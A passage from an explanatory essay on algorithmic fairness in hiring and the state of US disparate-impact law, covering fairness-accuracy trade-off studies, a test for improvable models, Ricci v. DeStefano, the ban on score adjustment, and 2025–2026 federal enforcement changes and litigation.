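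The proof assumes unlimited data and, more importantly, that the two groups are equally likely to succeed. Blum and Stangl admit this may not be realistic everywhere. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and classifiers, provided the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

Blum and Stangl also say that requiring equal selection rates, which is closer to the aim of the 2015 repair, does not recover the best classifier. They are right when the bias comes from people missing from the data. Suppose the best classifier would select half of each group, but half of the minority applicants who succeeded are missing. The classifier then selects only a third of the minority applicants who remain, and raising that share to half means selecting people who should be rejected.

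They are mistaken to say the same about mislabelled people. A wrong label does not remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier still selects half of each group and satisfies the constraint. Rejecting the whole minority would still require rejecting the whole majority. Equal selection rates can therefore correct mislabelling under the same assumptions as equality of opportunity.

The 2015 repair also works better when outcomes are mislabelled than when people are missing from the data. If the strongest minority applicants are missing, those who remain rank too high within their group, and the repair turns those ranks into scores that are too high.

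### Recent experiments

Studies on the standard datasets still usually find a trade-off. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* trained models on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and MEPS, a survey of medical spending, with gradually stronger fairness requirements. As the frontier would suggest, accuracy stayed fairly stable at first and fell more noticeably as the requirements became stricter.

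*A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) also found a consistent trade-off and proposes a formula for it:

fairness × accuracy = K

where K is a constant for each dataset. The formula is too pessimistic to be a general law, because it implies that a 10% gain in fairness always costs about 9% of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' simulation contradicts it. If fairness is one minus the gap in selection rates, the product in that simulation rises from 0.70 × 0.753 = 0.53 to 1 × 0.727 = 0.73.

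Both studies measured accuracy against recorded outcomes. Some of the loss of accuracy they report could therefore be an artefact of biased records, as in the college example. The experiments cannot show how much.

The largest recent study reached a very different result, in an area where the outcome is a sale price rather than someone's judgement. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined American property taxes using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of US counties. Local officials estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner in proportion. When they know little about the homes, their estimates drift towards the local average. If they value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the first owner pays tax on 150% of the home's value and the second on 90%. Smith and colleagues call assessments fairer when this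 extra burden on cheaper homes is smaller.

Researchers trained two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three facts about each home, such as its size and age, and the other used those three and up to twelve more. They tested the models on the most recent year of sales. With the added facts, accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

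That comparison might only show that the simpler models were poor, so Smith and colleagues also tried to improve on the assessments that counties actually use. They added Census data about each neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and the other nine had a trade-off. Average assessments fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, though the researchers did not know the race of individual owners.

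Even here, accuracy can improve while fairness gets worse. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an estimate that was too high. If most corrections go to expensive homes, the assessments become more accurate overall but less fair.

These findings don't show that the 2015 repair can be done without losing accuracy. Smith and colleagues define fairness by errors in the estimates, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by their definition, but the perfect selector in the hiring example fails the four-fifths rule. Their models also improved by gaining information, whereas the repair removes it. Still, the study is good evidence that systems in everyday use can be far from the frontier, and that collecting better data may reduce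 a disparity with less loss of accuracy than altering existing data.

### Searching for a fairer model that is just as accurate

Whether a particular model is on the frontier matters in court. When a plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative, the employer's natural reply is that any fairer model would predict less well. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a statistical test of that reply:

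1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to build a rival model, by any reasonable method.
3. Use the second part to check whether the rival is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity between them. Calculate a p-value, which is low only if all three improvements are too large to be plausibly due to chance.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. For a test at the 5% level, conclude that the existing model can be improved only if the median is below 2.5%.

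The repetition protects against cheating because a low median is much harder to get by luck than a single significant result. An analyst who needed only one significant result could keep splitting the data until one appeared by chance. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real splits of one dataset overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

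Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital's records of 48,784 patients. The hospital used commercial software to score patients' risk and automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme of extra care. The programme was for the sickest people, so they measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year. They measured unfairness by the difference between Black and White patients' averages. Their alternative model, a random forest, also enrolled about 3% of patients. The table gives the results from the first of seven splits.

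| Average number of illnesses among enrolled patients | Hospital's model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| White patients | 5.14 | 7.35 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.09 |

Under the hospital's model, Black patients in effect had to be sicker than White patients to be enrolled. The alternative model identified sicker patients in both groups and nearly eliminated this difference. The median p-value across the seven splits was 0.0001. Auerbach and colleagues conclude that the hospital could have cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy.

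A likely reason is that the hospital's model predicted the cost of care, while the rival predicted illness. If so, the gain came from choosing a better outcome to predict and did not require repairing the attributes. A model in the college example would similarly gain from better records.

The test can use other measures of fairness, including the difference in selection rates, and the 2015 repair could supply the rival model. A full repair is meant to remove the disparity entirely, but the proof that the test will detect an improvement in a large enough sample assumes that the rival's disparity does not shrink to zero. In simulations, the test still worked reasonably well with perfectly fair rivals. An analyst can also allow the rival a small loss of accuracy, which a repair might need.

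A negative result is harder to interpret, because the existing model may be on the frontier, the dataset may be too small, or the analyst may have searched badly. Auerbach and colleagues point to several search methods that are more systematic. Coston and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest disparity among all the models that meet a business requirement, and Gillis and colleagues (2024) look for the least discriminatory linear model. A plaintiff with a better search method could succeed where another had failed with the same data.

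The result also depends on what the organisation is allowed to count as accuracy. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the cost of enrolled patients' care instead of by their illnesses, they could no longer show that the hospital's model was improvable. A hospital would therefore have a much stronger defence if it could persuade a court that its legitimate aim was to find expensive patients rather than sick ones.

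## Whether repair is lawful and where the doctrine stands

An employer that repairs its data to avoid a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment, because the repair changes people's values according to their group. In the SAT example, a man and a woman both score 500, and the repair changes his score to 625 and hers to 437.5. If an employer then rejects the woman, her sex is part of the reason. The same is true of a white applicant whose score is lowered by a repair based on race. He could sue on the same terms as anyone else, since the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that courts may not hold majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard.

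Feldman and colleagues assume that Alice, the decision-maker in their example, may not use the protected attribute, X. But calculating a repaired value requires X, so the repair is circular as a legal remedy. Their abstract acknowledges that the approach resembles selection practices that had recently come under legal scrutiny. They also assume that whoever carries out the repair acts in good faith, but good faith did not protect New Haven, Connecticut, from liability in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).

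### Ricci v. DeStefano

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Feldman and colleagues later used the results in their experiments.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

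The selection ratios, from 0.34 to 0.59, were all far below four-fifths. The city's charter also required it to fill each job from the three highest scorers. This left ten candidates, all white, for the eight lieutenant jobs. Nine candidates, seven white and two Hispanic, were left for the seven captain jobs. No Black firefighter could be promoted, and the city, fearing a disparate impact suit, threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

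The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009 by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had made a decision because of race, whatever its reason for doing so. An employer may make such a decision to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Kennedy rejected both the firefighters' stricter proposal, that the employer must actually be breaking the law before it can act, and the city's looser one, that an honest belief should be enough.

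The disparity in New Haven's pass rates was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact case against the city. But the city would have lost only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. The majority found no strong evidence of either. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only that the city have good cause to believe the exams would not survive a challenge.

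An employer who relies on Bob's test would have serious trouble meeting this standard. If Bob refuses to certify a dataset, he has found that some rule could select the groups at very different rates. New Haven had much better evidence, because its own exams had actually produced the disparity, and it still lost. To justify a repair under *Ricci*, an employer would also need evidence about job-relatedness or alternatives, which neither the test nor the selection ratio provides.

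### The ban on adjusting test scores

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned a practice similar to the repair. During the 1980s, many state employment offices converted scores on a federal aptitude test into percentile ranks within each applicant's own racial group, a practice known as race norming. The first step of the repair also converts values into percentile ranks within each group. Subsection (l) of Title VII's section on unlawful employment practices now forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

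If New Haven had repaired its exam scores by race, as Feldman and colleagues did in their experiment, it would almost certainly have broken this rule. The subsection also bans setting a separate cut-off for each race, so the city could not have done that instead.

The *Ricci* majority read the ban broadly enough to cover some changes that apply to everyone. A proposed method called banding would have rounded scores to whole numbers and treated candidates with the same number as tied, which would have made more minority candidates eligible. Kennedy wrote that adopting banding after seeing the results, in order to raise minority candidates' standing, would have violated the ban. He thought changing the weights of the written and oral exams from 60/40 to 30/70 could well have violated it too.

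The subsection covers tests, and many columns in a hiring dataset are not tests. An employer who repaired applicants' postcodes or years of experience would probably fall outside it, but would still face an ordinary disparate treatment claim. It is less clear whether a model's output is a test. A score that a program gives applicants to rank them looks a lot like a test, and if courts agree, employers could not lawfully adjust that score by group either.

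### Training data, new applicants and the choice of model

An employer can use the protected attribute at several points, and the legal risk differs a great deal between them.

| What the employer changes | Does a person's treatment depend directly on their group? | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only runs Bob's test) | No | Few, though the results could become evidence in a lawsuit |
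| The training data | No | A claim that the employer changed the model in order to alter the racial balance |
| New applicants' test scores | Yes | The ban on adjusting scores |
| New applicants' other attributes | Yes | Disparate treatment under *Ricci* |
| Which of several models to use | No | A claim about motive, which is stronger if the employer switches after seeing live results |

Repairing only the training data looks much safer legally than repairing applicants' data, because the employer then applies the same formula to every new applicant's real values. But it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because the proof of that applies only to repaired values. Suppose an employer repairs past applicants' SAT scores and learns from them to accept anyone above 550. If it applies that cut-off to new applicants' raw scores, it selects 50% of women and 0.1% of men, the same as it would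 have without repair. A model with several columns might do somewhat better, because the repair can change how much weight the model gives each one.

The version of the repair method that Feldman and colleagues proved to work is the one the law is most likely to forbid, at least for employment tests.

Choosing between models is easier to defend. Suppose an employer tests two models on old records before using either. They predict performance equally well, and neither uses race, but one has a selection ratio of 0.6 and the other 0.85. If the employer chose the first, a plaintiff could point to the second as a less discriminatory alternative, and under the statute an employer can be liable for refusing such an alternative. It would be strange if adopting it were also illegal. The *Ricci* majority also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of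 every race have a fair opportunity.

The timing matters because people who have already taken a test expect the employer to honour the results. A company that retrains its model every year can change the next version without taking a job from anyone who earned it under the old one. Its legal position would be weaker if it ran the model on this year's applicants and then switched models because it disliked the racial mix of the results.

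### Race-aware design

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that courts should first ask whether a particular step in building a model discriminates at all. She says lawyers often assume that a designer who considers race has discriminated against white people, and then look to affirmative action law for a justification. Building a model involves many choices, such as which outcome to predict and whose records to use, and a designer can consider race in making them without treating any applicant worse because of it. If the old records were biased, correcting them does not deprive the favoured group of anything it was entitled to.

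Her argument is convincing for audits, better training data and most choices between models. It is less convincing for full repair of new applicants' data, where two people with the same original score get different repaired scores because of their group.

Jason Bent goes further in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), arguing that voluntary race-aware design should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. He can draw on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII. But in 2023 the Court struck down race-conscious college admissions, and some lawyers now doubt that it would decide *Weber* and *Johnson* the same way.

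The federal government now takes the opposite view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written for the EEOC, treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, neither repairing only the training data nor leaving race out of the model would help.

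This is hard to reconcile with another part of the same opinion. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an alternative that works equally well and has a smaller racial disparity. An employer who learns of such an alternative therefore has a legal reason, based on race, to adopt it. The two positions are compatible only if the employer can say that it adopted the alternative for some other purpose, such as removing an arbitrary requirement. The position on liability seems closer to the statute, because Congress wrote the less discriminatory alternative into it.

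Employers have also lost a defence well suited to the 2015 method. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines let an employer study its own practices and, if it found an actual or potential adverse impact, take "reasonable action" that could be openly race-conscious. The employer did not have to show that it had broken the law. It could have argued that Bob's test was such a study and the repair such an action, although the later ban on adjusting scores would have limited the argument. The EEOC rescinded the guidelines in the summer of 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defence.

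### The Justice Department's case against the doctrine

Justice Scalia predicted in *Ricci* that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. He argued that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so. He suggested that treating a disparity only as a tool for finding hidden intentional discrimination could avoid the conflict.

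The Office of Legal Counsel adopted that suggestion in June 2026. It concluded that disparate impact is constitutional only where a practice reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it set three conditions. The employer needs to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that this particular practice caused the disparity and that any proposed alternative is equally effective, including in cost.

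The first condition would change the law most. The opinion presumes that certain requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two things Duke Power required. The Office of Legal Counsel tries to reconcile this with *Griggs* by noting the serious risk that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose. That is a fair point about the company, but the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without relying on discriminatory intent, so the opinion replaces the reasoning of *Griggs* with different reasoning.

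The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Under *Callais*, a state is liable for a discriminatory result only if the circumstances strongly suggest that it discriminated on purpose. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, replies that *Callais* concerned a deliberately race-based electoral map and that Title VII's employment provisions are race-neutral.

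Gail Heriot, a law professor whose work the opinion cites repeatedly, makes a more practical complaint. In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), she argues that it is hard to think of a real job qualification without a disparate impact on some group. If so, nearly every employer is open to a claim, and the EEOC has extraordinary discretion over whom to pursue.

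The New York bias audits give Heriot's premise some support, since more than half of them contained a ratio below 0.8. But as Burrows points out, the law forbids only unjustified disparities. Her reply is weaker the more it costs an employer to prove that a test is good. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation in the Uniform Guidelines for one common type of validation study, and a small company could easily decide that adjusting its hiring numbers is cheaper.

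The main factual dispute is whether employers do this. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) reprints the abstract of a reply to the opinion by Kim and Olatunde Johnson, a law professor at Columbia. They argue that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that nothing in Title VII requires racial proportionality. In *Ricci*, the opinion's main example, the city did throw out a test because of race, but it lost the case, which suggests that existing law can already restrain employers who overreact. The practice Raghavan and Kim described, of firms rebuilding hiring models until the ratio passes, offers some better evidence for the Justice Department's worry.

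Burrows argues for the doctrine. She describes a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. Many of them had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. She thinks AI makes such cases more likely, because software can reject large numbers of people based on irrelevant data. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to check whether their software predicts performance at all. The hospital's risk scores in the study by Auerbach and colleagues are an example of what such a check can find.

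### Federal enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That September, the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* likewise reports that the agency did not intend to pursue such claims.

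The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, may not last much longer. In July 2026, the OPM, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, though agencies often miss such dates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review by October. In October it also revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticised the agency's advice on background checks in June.

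Rescinding the Guidelines would have limited legal effect. The EEOC states that its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was never binding law. The statute itself provides both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence. But employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related, according to the National Law Review. Courts might still use the Guidelines' methods, because those methods reflect decades of research and earlier rulings.

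A separate EEOC proposal could do more harm to the 2015 test because it would end employers' duty to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnic group. Bob needs that information to run his test. The proposal must still go through public comment. The National Law Review advises employers to keep the records and to have lawyers direct any analysis so that it is more likely to stay confidential.

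Outside employment, the effect of a federal retreat depends on whether anyone else can sue.

Private plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims in housing. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and an agency cannot overrule that decision. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations, which would leave the details to the courts.

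Disparate-impact claims are less secure in lending, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that it does not. Repair would be difficult for many lenders anyway. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop them from asking applicants for their race or sex, so they would not know whose data to change.

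The retreat most affects programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers these programmes, bans only intentional discrimination. The rules on disparate impact came from agency regulations that private plaintiffs could not enforce, and the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations in December 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's own statute, so nobody else can bring these cases under it.

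### What an employer still has to worry about

Title VII itself has not changed. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer interviewed for SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. Employers will presumably defend themselves with the opinion's arguments, which some judges may accept.

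States also have their own laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* to remind companies that disparate impact liability remains enforceable and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The group includes California, New York and Illinois, so a large national employer would find it hard to avoid all of them. The guidance recommends collecting data to check that policies are fair, which is roughly what Bob does. It creates no new obligations. If the Supreme Court accepted the Justice Department's argument in full, the federal Constitution would override state law.

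The best-known private lawsuit about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

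The judge has not decided whether the software had a disparate impact, but under her rulings a vendor may have to answer for results across many employers at once. The selection ratio is more useful as evidence in such a case, because a vendor's software can screen far more applicants than any single employer does.

The age claim would also survive the Justice Department's constitutional argument. A different statute covers age, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left it aside because age distinctions are not as constitutionally suspect as racial ones. However, employers have an easier defence under that statute, since they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

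Disparate-impact law still applies, but a certificate that a dataset is free of disparate impact is less useful to an employer than it was in 2015. The risk of a federal investigation was once the most obvious reason to care about the four-fifths rule. The remaining risk comes mainly from private lawsuits and state officials, and courts give the rule less weight.

### The Montgomery County schools case

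On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The case concerns equal protection under the Constitution, not employers' liability for disparate impact under Title VII, but it could affect anyone who designs a neutral rule with race in mind.

About a decade ago, the county began to consider poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students in the selective programmes fell. A group of parents sued in 2020. The county then introduced a lottery, for which students qualify by their standardised test scores. Students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to enter, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports.

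This is close to the 2015 repair, but it groups students by school instead of race. As under the Texas admissions policy, the cut-off depends on the student's school, and the county does not need to know anyone's race. The parents say the policy's purpose was to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans, while the county calls it a "colorblind lottery".

The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding the policy's purpose. They compared Asian American students' share of the places with their share of the applicants, and found that these students were still doing better than average. The parents argue that courts should consider other evidence of discrimination too. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must show that the policy harmed it disproportionately.

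Whether a policy harmed a group can depend on what its results are compared with. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places are Asian American, and they won 50 places under the old policy but win 35 under the new one. By the lower courts' measure, the new policy did not harm them, because their share of the places (35%) is larger than their share of the applicants (30%). Compared with the old policy, though, they lost 15 of their 50 places.

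A full repair aims to select every group at the same rate, and a rule that does so would always pass the lower courts' comparison. The parents' lawyers objected to the Supreme Court that a government could therefore set racial targets, meet them and never have to answer questions about its intent.

If the Court sides with the parents, their lawsuit could go ahead, but they would still have to prove that the county meant to discriminate. Public bodies that design neutral rules to reduce a racial gap could then expect more trials about their motives, with their internal emails and planning documents as evidence. If the county wins, a neutral rule that goes no further than equal selection rates would be very hard to challenge as intentional discrimination.

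The effect on private employers is harder to predict, because the equal protection guarantee binds only governments. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the case could affect employment, and the *Ricci* majority borrowed its "strong basis in evidence" standard from constitutional cases. But Title VII protects each individual, so a rejected applicant who can prove that race was a reason for the decision may not need to show that their whole group did badly. A ruling for the county would therefore protect an employer less than it would protect a school.

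Neither outcome in the Montgomery County case would much help an employer who repairs new applicants' data by race, because the case is about how to prove a hidden racial purpose and the repair uses race openly.
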